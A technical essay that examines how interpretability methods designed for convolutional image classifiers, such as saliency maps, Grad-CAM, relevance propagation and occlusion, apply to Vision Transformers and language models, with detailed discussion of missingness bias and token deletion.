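# Applying interpretability methods built for convolutional networks to Transformers

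## The two kinds of network and the methods in question

Interpretability research tries to establish what a trained neural network responds to and why it gave one output rather than another. Much of its toolkit dates from 2009 to 2017 and was developed mostly on image classifiers, especially convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. Some tools cover part of the image and measure how far the class score falls. Others synthesise an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, or trace a class score back to the pixels. Most large models are now Transformers, which process a sequence of tokens, such as image patches, words or pieces of words, and mix information between them through an operation called attention. Engineers often run the older tools on Transformers after changing only a few lines of code. Whether the results are still meaningful depends on how the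 two kinds of network differ internally.

### One picture through AlexNet

AlexNet made convolution the standard approach to image recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where entrants sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the right label was missing from the five best guesses of an AlexNet variant on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million learned parameters in all.

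A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights. A filter starts in one corner of the picture, multiplies the numbers under it by its weights, adds up the products, then moves four pixels along and repeats. The sums from each filter form a grid of 55 by 55 cells, called a feature map or channel. The published input width of 224 does not quite produce this grid, since (224 − 11)/4 + 1 is 54.25 (Henry, 2025). A width of 227 gives exactly 55, and CaffeNet uses that input size. CaffeNet is the version of AlexNet used for the demonstrations in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019).

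The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of cells, moving two cells at a time, which shrinks the grid to 27 by 27. The second convolutional layer keeps that size, another pooling step reduces it to 13 by 13, and the third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers leave it unchanged. The last convolutional layer therefore has 256 feature maps of 169 cells each. One more pooling step reduces the grid to 6 by 6. The network then joins all 9,216 values into a single vector and passes it through two layers of 4,096 units each to produce 1,000 class scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities.

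Each cell in a feature map corresponds to a place in the picture, which is the important property for interpretation. Given the filter sizes and strides, a unit in the fifth layer depends on a window of 163 by 163 pixels, about half the area of the picture, and the windows of neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart. No pixel outside the window can affect the unit, and pixels near the window's centre affect it through many more paths than pixels at the edge. The same filters apply at every position, so when an object moves across the picture, the activations it produces move across the map. This correspondence ends at the fully connected layers, where every unit depends on the whole picture.

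### The same picture through a Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the Transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the same length. The model puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. It then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, since nothing else in the model records where a patch came from.

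Twelve identical-looking layers follow, each with its own weights. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the 197 vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalisation: it shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scaling. MSA is multi-head self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and, in the notation of a review by Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), *Explainability of Vision Transformers*, attention is

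$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens' values. The weights sum to one and depend on how well the receiving token's query matches each token's key. Twelve "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The MLP is a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately. It widens the token's vector to 3,072 entries, applies GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), and narrows the vector again.

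The plus signs in the formula mean that attention and feed-forward layers add to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream.

A convolutional filter also takes a weighted sum, but it uses the same weights for every picture and covers only a few neighbouring cells. A Transformer computes its attention weights from each picture, and they cover all 197 tokens from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a convolutional network has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure built into every layer, whereas in a ViT only the feed-forward layers are local. Before training, even the ViT's position embeddings carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the model has to learn all such relations from data.

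The read-out also differs, because the classifier takes only the class token's final vector. The final vectors of the 196 patch tokens therefore have no influence on the score, and the score's gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. The patches contribute to the score earlier, through attention.

### What changes when the tokens are words

The body of a language model is nearly the same as that of a Vision Transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues copied the dimensions of ViT-Base from BERT, a Transformer that learns language by restoring corrupted text. GPT models learn by predicting the next token.

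Language models also differ from image classifiers in their inputs and outputs. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word enters as an index into a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector stored under that index. Changing the vector slightly generally produces one that matches no word. Text is a sequence of varying length rather than a grid, and a token's neighbours are those before and after it. In a GPT-type model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so information moves only forward through the text. An image classifier gives one set of 1,000 scores, while a GPT-type model scores every entry in its vocabulary at every position, so explaining its output requires first choosing which of these scores to explain.

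### Where the methods came from

The oldest of the methods, activation maximisation, was first tried on deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, two older designs, rather than on convolutional networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* to compare what different deep architectures learn beyond the first layer, whose weights can be displayed directly as pictures. The method keeps the network fixed and starts from random pixels. It then repeatedly computes the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to those pixels, takes a step in that direction and rescales the picture to a fixed norm, until the activation stops rising. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and on natural-image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which they had not expected. The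 basic procedure does worse on bigger networks. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output in which it produces high-frequency noise that the network confidently labels a bell pepper. Later users therefore add a penalty or a blur that pushes the picture towards natural images.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued that without insight into a network, improving it comes down to trial and error. They introduced two tools to provide that insight. Occlusion slides a grey square over the image and records the classifier's output at each position. They used it to check whether the model locates the object or relies on its surroundings. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top label to "tennis ball". The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from a single activation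 in some layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the layers backwards. It reverses each pooling step using the recorded positions of the maxima, applies a ReLU, and filters with the same weights, flipped. The result is an image of the structure that caused the activation. When they applied the deconvnet to AlexNet's early layers, they found artefacts from the coarse stride of four pixels. They changed the first layer to 7 by 7 filters with a stride of two, and classification improved.

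A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers. Their class images maximise $S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$, where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax. They avoided the probability after the softmax because an optimiser can raise it just by lowering the other classes' scores. The same paper introduced gradient saliency, which ranks the pixels of a given picture by their influence on the score. Near a picture $I_0$ the score is roughly linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. The saliency map shows the magnitude of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour channels, and requires one backward pass. The paper also showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing, differing only in how the signal passes back through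 a ReLU.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not the same as a share of the score. Relevance propagation aims at shares. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted a signed number for every pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against, with the numbers adding up to the classifier's output. They start with the output as the total relevance and pass it down layer by layer. In the basic rule, unit $k$ hands to its input $i$ the amount

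$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the input and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. Suppose a unit with relevance 8 has three inputs that contribute 3, 2 and −1 to its sum of 4. They receive 6, 4 and −2, which again add up to 8. Bach and colleagues stress that conserving the total does not by itself make an explanation meaningful. They give a rule that conserves it perfectly and yet assigns every input the same sign as the output.

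The last family works on the feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted a classifier to show where an object is although its training labels name only what is in the picture. Their class activation map (CAM) rests on a rearranged sum. Number the cells of the last feature map by $p$, and let $A_k(p)$ be the value of channel $k$ at cell $p$. If the network adds up each channel over all cells and then weights the channels by $w_k^c$ to obtain the class score, then

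$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big( \sum_p A_k(p) \Big) = \sum_p \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A_k(p) \Big),$$

and the inner sum on the right is the contribution of one cell. AlexNet has fully connected layers in the way, so Zhou and colleagues cut them off, put in a new convolutional layer and a pooled read-out, and retrained. The share of validation images whose top label was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two more convolutional layers brought it back to 44.9%.

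*Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju and colleagues, requires no changes to the network's architecture, so it also works on networks that keep their fully connected layers and on captioning models. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the final convolutional layer and averages it over the cells of each channel. It then uses these averages as weights to sum the channels, and sets negative values in the result to zero. For a network of the kind that CAM requires, the averaged gradient equals $w_k^c$, so the two methods differ only in that Grad-CAM removes the negative values.

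### What the methods take for granted

Each method relies on properties that convolutional networks have, at least roughly. The table shows which methods rely on each property and which networks have it.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 | GPT-type language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input can change smoothly | Activation maximisation, class images, gradient saliency | Holds | Holds | Broken: words are discrete, and only their vectors can move |
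| A unit belongs to a place | Deconvnet, CAM, Grad-CAM | Holds up to the last convolutional layer | Broken as a guarantee: attention can bring in any patch from layer one | Broken as a guarantee: attention can bring in any earlier token |
| A channel detects one thing | Activation maximisation of hidden units, deconvnet, CAM, Grad-CAM | Holds roughly | In doubt | In doubt |
| Layers are nearly piecewise linear, with fixed weights | Gradient saliency, deconvnet, relevance propagation | Nearly holds | Broken by attention, layer normalisation and GELU | Broken in the same way |
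| The score pools the last feature map | CAM strictly, Grad-CAM loosely | Broken as built, holds after the retraining for CAM | Broken: the score comes from the class token | Broken: the next-word scores come from the last token |

The column for AlexNet has exceptions too. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild the network before they could apply CAM to it, and they expected from earlier work that each channel would map one visual pattern. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces, which might still count as one pattern in a loose sense. The concern that a unit represents several things is greater for Transformers because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

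A network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling is piecewise linear. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, and each pooling step selects its largest input. As long as small changes to the image do not alter any of these choices, the network is a linear function and its gradient describes it exactly. AlexNet departs from piecewise linearity only in its first two layers, which divide each activation by a measure of the activity in nearby channels. A Transformer departs from it throughout, because attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. The gradient still exists, so a saliency map can still be computed, but the linear approximation behind it may hold over a much smaller range. Relevance propagation has a more specific difficulty because its rule divides relevance according to fixed weights $w_{ik}$, whereas the model computes attention weights from the input.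 Anyone applying the method has to decide whether to treat attention weights as constants or to send relevance back through the queries and keys as well.

Occlusion is not in the table because it uses nothing inside the network. It only requires covering part of the input and reading the output. It assumes that covering a region with a grey square is the same as removing what was there. When a model reacts to the square itself, this is called missingness bias.

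### Three senses of "transfer"

A claim that a method transfers to Transformers can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It may mean only that the method runs, meaning the code accepts the model and returns a map, a picture or a list of scores. It may mean that the output is faithful, meaning it matches what the model used. Or it may mean that the output supports the same conclusion as it did on a convolutional network, for instance that the bright region of a map is the part of the input image that raised the score.

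Published lists of applicable methods mostly concern the weakest of these. Kashefi and colleagues report that researchers have applied Grad-CAM and integrated gradients directly to vision Transformers. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Researchers had to adapt relevance propagation first, and also SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit. We can infer little about what Grad-CAM's maps show from the fact that it needed no changes.

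CAM illustrates the gap. Suppose an engineer alters ViT-B/16 to classify from the average of the 196 final patch vectors, ignoring the class token, and then retrains it. The rearranged sum of Zhou and colleagues then applies unchanged. It yields a 14 by 14 map whose cells add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant, as they did on the rebuilt AlexNet. The map therefore shows exactly how much each final token contributed. Now suppose the brightest cell lies over a dog's ear. In the convolutional network, the filters tie that cell to a window centred on the ear, and there is evidence that the tie holds in practice: Zeiler and Fergus found that activity in a top-layer map fell sharply when the grey square covered the structure that their visualisation had shown. In the altered ViT, the token behind that cell has been through twelve rounds of attention, any of which could have brought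 in information from elsewhere in the picture. The token may still describe mostly the ear, and training could well produce that, but the architecture doesn't require it and the map would look the same either way.

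## Occlusion on image transformers

The grey-square occlusion of Zeiler and Fergus runs on a Vision Transformer (ViT) without changes to the model. However, the square affects the input differently than in a convolutional network, because a ViT cuts the image into patches before its first layer. A plain ViT also allows a patch to be removed without using a square.

### Setting up the map

An occlusion map requires four decisions: how large the covered region is, how far it moves between measurements (the stride), what replaces the covered pixels, and which output to record. The program first runs the untouched image and stores its score $S_c(x)$ for the class of interest. It then covers a region $r$, runs the model again and computes the drop

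$$d(r) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus r}),$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with that region covered. It repeats this at every position, draws each drop where the square was, and averages where squares overlap. A negative drop means that the score rose, for instance because the region held evidence for another class.

On ViT-B/16, the obvious choice is a 16-pixel square aligned with the patches, which changes exactly one of the 196 patch tokens at the input. If the square moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, so no patch disappears and all four acquire an artificial corner. Besides the forward pass for the untouched image, a stride of 16 takes 14 × 14 = 196 passes and a stride of 8 takes 27 × 27 = 729. Of the 729 positions, 196 cover one whole patch, 364 cover halves of two patches and 169 cover quarters of four. The stride-8 map therefore mixes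 three kinds of intervention, and a regular texture in it may come from the patch grid.

How much it matters whether masks line up with patches depends on the model. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches, then repeated the test with the masks shifted slightly so that no masked square matched a patch. Most of their Transformers behaved much as before, but the accuracy of ViT-L, which has over 300 million parameters, fell significantly. They suspect the cause is its size or its lack of the heavy data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) used for the others. Testing a few images with both aligned and shifted squares will show whether a given model is sensitive to alignment.

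The choice of score matters most when the model is confident. Suppose covering a region lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.99 to 0.93. The map shows a drop of only 0.06, but the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 4.6 to 2.6. The class score before the softmax avoids this compression, but it can fall along with every other class's score without changing the prediction. Log-odds are a reasonable default for a single image.

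A patch filled with grey still produces a token in a ViT. If preprocessing subtracts the dataset's average colour, a patch of that colour becomes a block of zeros, which the linear map turns into a constant vector. The model then adds the position embedding as usual. The resulting token has a key and a value like any other, and all the other tokens can still attend to it.

### Deleting the patch

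A plain ViT permits something that a standard convolutional network doesn't. After the model has turned the patches into tokens and added the position embeddings, the program can drop some tokens and pass on the rest. If $D$ is the set of deleted tokens and $s_{ij}$ the scaled match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, attention becomes

$$\sum_{j\notin D}\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\notin D}e^{s_{im}}}\,v_j ,$$

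so the remaining tokens share the full weight among themselves. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation handle each token separately and need no change. The order of the steps is important. A program that deletes patches first and numbers the survivors afterwards would tell the model that they sit somewhere else in the picture. The class token has to stay, since the classifier reads from it.

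Deleting tokens avoids the choice of fill colour, but it has drawbacks. Only whole tokens can be deleted, so the map cannot be finer than 14 by 14, and deleting a region with an irregular outline removes every patch it touches. Each token is either kept or deleted, which rules out methods that adjust a partly transparent mask by gradient descent. A model that has only ever processed 197 tokens may also behave differently when given 99, so whether deletion is harmless has to be tested.

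Many image Transformers do not allow tokens to be deleted this simply. Deletion requires every operation after the patches become tokens to accept any number of them. The Swin Transformer computes attention inside square windows of fixed size and, between stages, merges each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring tokens into one, so a missing token leaves a hole in a grid that the next step needs to be complete. PiT and LeViT also shrink a complete grid from stage to stage. A plain ViT that classifies from the average of its patch tokens still allows deletion, because it can average whichever tokens remain. For the designs with a grid, one has to fill in pixels instead or write special handling for the holes.

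### A ResNet with black squares against a ViT with missing tokens

The main evidence for deletion comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), who coined the term "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a small ViT with 22 million. Both models were trained with the same basic augmentation, random crops and horizontal flips. They removed increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted the tokens for ViT-S.

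One of their pictures shows a flatworm. ResNet-50 misclassified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whichever patches they removed. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug". The ResNet's answers are reasonable descriptions of a picture full of black squares, which suggests that it was responding to the squares themselves and not just to the loss of what they covered.

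The same thing happened across the dataset. An unbiased classifier should spread its predictions roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes, because the images are spread that way. As black patches accumulated, ResNet-50 shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S kept a nearly uniform distribution. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which lost evidence does not easily explain. To check whether the new predictions were still related to the image, Jain and colleagues measured how close they were to the original ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to it, while those of ViT-S were still related.

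Jain and colleagues then tested how this affects an explanation method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME switches off many regions at once, at random, and records the class score. After repeating this 1,000 times in this study, it fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions were on, and each region's weight is its importance. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, every combination of red, green and blue at zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed hardly better than random ones. For ViT-S the rankings agreed perfectly, but this is true by construction, because the masked tokens are deleted and no fill colour enters the computation. The perfect agreement shows that deletion removes an arbitrary choice, not that the ranking is right.

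The top-$k$ ablation test comes closer to that. It removes the $k$ patches that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. A good explanation should change them with fewer patches removed than a poor one. Jain and colleagues tried four rankings on each network: its own LIME explanation, that of an identical network trained from another random seed, that of the other architecture, and a random order. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate because the black squares disrupted them wherever they were placed. On ViT-S, the model's own explanation worked best, the one from the other seed came second, and the ResNet's and the random ranking had little effect. Deletion therefore gave explanations that are specific to the model. However, the test removes patches the same way LIME did when it made the ranking, so any peculiarity of deletion that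 shaped the ranking would also improve its result on the test.

### How much of this is due to the mask?

The comparison changes both the architecture and the occlusion method, because the convolutional network gets images with black squares while the Transformer has tokens removed. Some of the Transformer's advantage might come from its architecture and would remain if it also got images with black squares.

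In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for ViT-S, to separate the effect of the network from that of the masking method. ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures (class spread, changed predictions and relatedness) whether patches were deleted or blacked out, and deleting them worked better. Both the network and the masking method therefore matter, and an engineer who can only black out pixels is still better off with a ViT than with a standard ResNet.

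The bias also depends on training. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, most of the bias went away, and the top-$k$ test could distinguish the network's own explanation from the others. ViT-S, retrained with half its tokens deleted, behaved much as it had before. This is the best available answer to the worry about unfamiliar sequence lengths, because if deletion had badly disrupted the original ViT-S, retraining should have changed its behaviour more. The drawback of retraining the ResNet is that it produces a different model, and an explanation of that model may not hold for the one in use.

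*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows that masking can also be improved in a convolutional network without retraining, by carrying the mask through the network and applying it at every layer. Before each convolution, the method fills the cells just inside the masked region with the average of their visible neighbours, ring by ring, until the filled border is as wide as the filter. This prevents a sharp edge that would otherwise activate edge-detecting filters. The method then updates the mask so that an output cell counts as visible if any of its inputs was. At the end, the network averages over visible cells only.

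Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16-pixel patches from ResNet-50's input and averaged its accuracy over all amounts of removal. The average was 0.18 with black squares, 0.24 with grey squares and 0.58 with layer masking. For AlexNet, the averages were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.45. Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. Greying out LIME's 20 highest-ranked segments left ResNet-50's accuracy at 0.70 when LIME had used black squares, 0.61 with grey squares and 0.33 with layer masking, where lower is better. The ResNet's useless explanations in the study by Jain and colleagues are therefore due to the black squares at least as much as to convolution. Even so, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT, a ViT trained with strong augmentation, tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet with layer masking.

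Their results also give a reason not to choose a fill by habit. A ResNet-50 trained with grey rectangles reached 0.72 with grey squares but 0.61 with layer masking. Under the older training, the same architecture had scored 0.24 with grey squares. Anyone who compares networks under occlusion needs to know how they were trained, because an architecture's apparent robustness may come from training with the same fill used in the test.

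Missingness bias depends on the mask's shape as well as its colour. A black mask with the exact outline of a pair of sunglasses still suggests sunglasses. To measure the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered each object along its outline, then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and compared accuracy with the two masks. ResNet-50 depended least on the outline with layer masking. With black fill, it often labelled a hidden prairie grouse as a black grouse. The fill can therefore supply evidence for another class, in which case the drop at that position exaggerates the importance of what the fill covers.

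They expect token deletion to make a Transformer insensitive to the mask's shape as well as its colour. They are right about colour but overstate the case for shape, because the surviving tokens keep their position codes, so the outline of the gap is still available to the model in steps of 16 pixels. Their shape experiments used convolutional networks, so they don't show how much a ViT uses that outline.

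### When the score hardly moves

Image transformers tolerate missing patches, which makes removal cleaner but the resulting map harder to read. Naseer and colleagues set random patches to black on ImageNet validation images. With half the image black, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, while DeiT-S, which is of similar size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the image black. When they shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black canvas, DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. The grey-trained ResNet suggests that part of the gap is due to training. They also compared the vector passed to DeiT-B's classifier with and without half the patches and found a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

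If a model performs almost as well with half the image removed, covering one of 196 patches will rarely change its output much. A small drop may mean that the patch was irrelevant or that another part of the image supplied the same evidence. For example, a classifier might give "dog" a probability of 0.95 when at least one of two eyes is visible and 0.20 when neither is. Covering either eye alone produces no drop, and neither does covering a piece of lawn, but covering both eyes produces a drop of 0.75. The single-patch map correctly records the zero drop for each eye, but this doesn't show that the eyes were irrelevant.

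Sampling methods partly solve this because they remove many regions together. Suppose LIME hides each eye independently in half of its trials. Hiding the first eye makes no difference when the second is visible and a difference of 0.75 when the second is hidden, so the first eye's weight is 0.375, while the lawn's is zero. RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) also masks regions at random, but instead of fitting a model, it scores each region by the average output over the masks that left it visible. In the example, an eye scores 0.95 and the lawn 0.76, so only differences within a RISE map are meaningful. The original RISE darkens pixels with smooth masks that cut across a ViT's patches. Transformer Input Sampling adapts RISE by sampling which tokens to keep, so it needs no replacement values.

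Occlusion methods need a model that still works when much of the image is missing. Naseer and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 gets almost no answers right with half the patches blacked out, so a LIME run that hides that many patches measures a model that is nearly always wrong. A ViT still recognises most images with the same share of its tokens deleted, so occlusion methods gain the most from the move from convolutional networks to Transformers.

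Plain occlusion can be checked with less computation. One check is to delete the top 10 or 20 patches together and compare the drop in the class score with the drop from deleting random groups of the same size. Another is to keep only those patches and see whether the model still predicts the class. If it does, and deleting the patches caused no drop, they were sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, which a single heat map cannot show.

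### Counting the sets of regions that suffice

The second check can become a systematic search. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024), Jiang, Khorram and Li divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid, so that each cell covers four patches of a ViT-B/16. They looked for minimal sufficient sets, which are groups of cells that give at least 90% of the model's probability for the full image when everything else is blurred, and that contain no smaller group that does the same. A beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations at each step, finds several such sets per image. They then removed cells from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original probability. They did this for 5,000 images, and the table gives averages per image for some of the networks.

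| Network | Kind | Sufficient sets | Cells per set | Subsets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older CNN | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older CNN | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | CNN with modern augmentation | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN that borrows Transformer design choices | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S | Plain ViT | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | The same, trained to imitate a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
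| Swin-T | Transformer with windowed attention | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways that networks respond to missing parts. A network with few surviving subsets is "disjunctive", meaning that each set works nearly as a unit, and when one fails, another can take over. A "compositional" network adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one only lowers its confidence somewhat. Most CNNs and the distilled Transformers fall on the disjunctive side, while ConvNeXt and the undistilled Transformers fall on the compositional side. Larger sets have more subsets to begin with, which inflates the last column for Swin-T. Set size can't explain the result for ConvNeXt-T, which has about as many sets as ResNet50-C2, of about the same size, but more than nine times as many surviving subsets.

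So attention doesn't explain the difference between the models. To find its source, Jiang and colleagues retrained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with smaller filters or windows and with different normalisation. Reducing the receptive field (the area that a unit can draw on) cut the count by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, the usual choice in older CNNs, cut it by nearly 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. They tentatively suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction because it treats each channel separately.

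Hiding a region may cause no drop in a disjunctive network because the remaining regions include a complete alternative. In a compositional network, hiding a region that contributed may cause only a small drop because the evidence was spread over many regions. The two occlusion maps may look equally faint, and the reader can't tell from the label "Transformer" which case applies, because DeiT-S switches from one type to the other when its training includes a CNN teacher. Jiang and colleagues blurred the hidden cells instead of deleting tokens, as they had to for Swin and the CNNs. Jain and colleagues found that they could often still guess the class of a fully blurred image, so the counted sets may be less self-sufficient than they appear.

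Jiang and colleagues also produced heat maps from one network and tested the highlighted regions on another. Regions chosen by older CNNs worked well on all the networks, while regions chosen by ConvNeXt worked much less well on the older CNNs. The first result seems to conflict with the top-$k$ test on ViT-S, where a ResNet's explanation did little better than a random order. The explanations may account for the difference, since the ResNet's came from LIME with black squares. The two tests also measure different things, because revealing a region shows whether it is enough on its own, while removing it shows whether the model can do without it. Neither result justifies explaining a Transformer with a heat map from a CNN.

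### Searching for shortcuts one token at a time

Token deletion has since become a way to audit models. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) delete each of ViT-B/16's 196 tokens in turn and record the fall in the probability of the correct class. They then use two indices to compare the tokens inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object. One divides the average influence of the tokens outside the box by the average inside it. The other, the maximum index, divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside, so a value above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box.

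They applied this to three ViT-B/16 models that differ only in training: one supervised and two pretrained with self-supervised learning (DINO and MAE). On the 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, after excluding those the object nearly fills, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The models therefore relied on the surroundings to different degrees. Among the images with high values, the researchers found photographs in which a watermark influenced the prediction more than the object did. On mammograms, some fine-tuned models gave weight to tissue outside the breast.

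A high maximum index is a reason to inspect the image, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on a shortcut. For the supervised model, the class with the highest maximum index was "space bar", at 4.99, where the box surrounds one key but the rest of the keyboard is also good evidence for the class. The maximum index also rises for small objects, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that it detects shortcuts better there. Some of that rise is expected from the size of the box alone. If a box contains 20 of the 196 tokens and influence were scattered at random, the most influential token would fall outside the box about 90% of the time. A fair baseline would shuffle the influence values over the image and recompute the index.

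Windowed designs contradict the claim that token deletion is widely applicable to any vision Transformer. Deleting single tokens can also miss redundant evidence, such as two eyes when either one is enough for the prediction. If a watermark covering ten patches determines the prediction, the model may still detect it after losing any one patch, and the map will then show ten small drops or none. Also deleting connected groups of tokens, at two or three sizes, would catch many such cases with a modest number of extra passes.

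## Occlusion on language models

In text, occlusion removes a word, a sentence or a whole document instead of covering an image patch. If a word consists of several tokens, occlusion has to remove all of them together, because the model can often guess the word from the tokens that remain.

For a classifier, the score is the probability or log-odds of its label. For a model that writes text, the program usually keeps the response $R$ that the model has already given and measures how probable it still is. If $C$ is the supplied text, $Q$ the question and $u$ the removed unit, the drop is

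$$d(u)=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C_{\setminus u},Q).$$

The program feeds the model the original response, rather than having it generate a new one, and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. Removing each unit in turn, which researchers call leave-one-out, takes one forward pass per unit plus one for the intact text.

### Ways to remove a word

Take the sentence "The film is dull and tedious" and suppose that "dull" has to go.

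| Method | Grammar | Positions | What later tokens can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Breaks: "The film is and tedious" | Later words move up one place | Nothing of the word |
| Mask token | Keeps a slot for an adjective | Unchanged | The mask token, which most GPT-type models lack |
| Padding token | Leaves a gap | Unchanged | Nothing if the program also blocks attention to padding, as is usual; otherwise a meaningless token |
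| Substitute word | Intact if the word fits | Unchanged if the token count is the same | The new word, which brings its own evidence |
| Blocked attention | Leaves a gap | Unchanged | Nothing, provided the block covers every layer |

In a GPT-type model, removing "dull" by any method affects only the tokens after it. By the second layer, "and" may already hold information from "dull", so if a program only stops the last token from attending to "dull", the last token can still get that information from "and". Stopping every other token from attending to "dull" in every layer has the same effect as deleting a patch token from a ViT after the position embeddings are added. The program cannot remove the last token of a prompt this way, because the next-word scores come from it.

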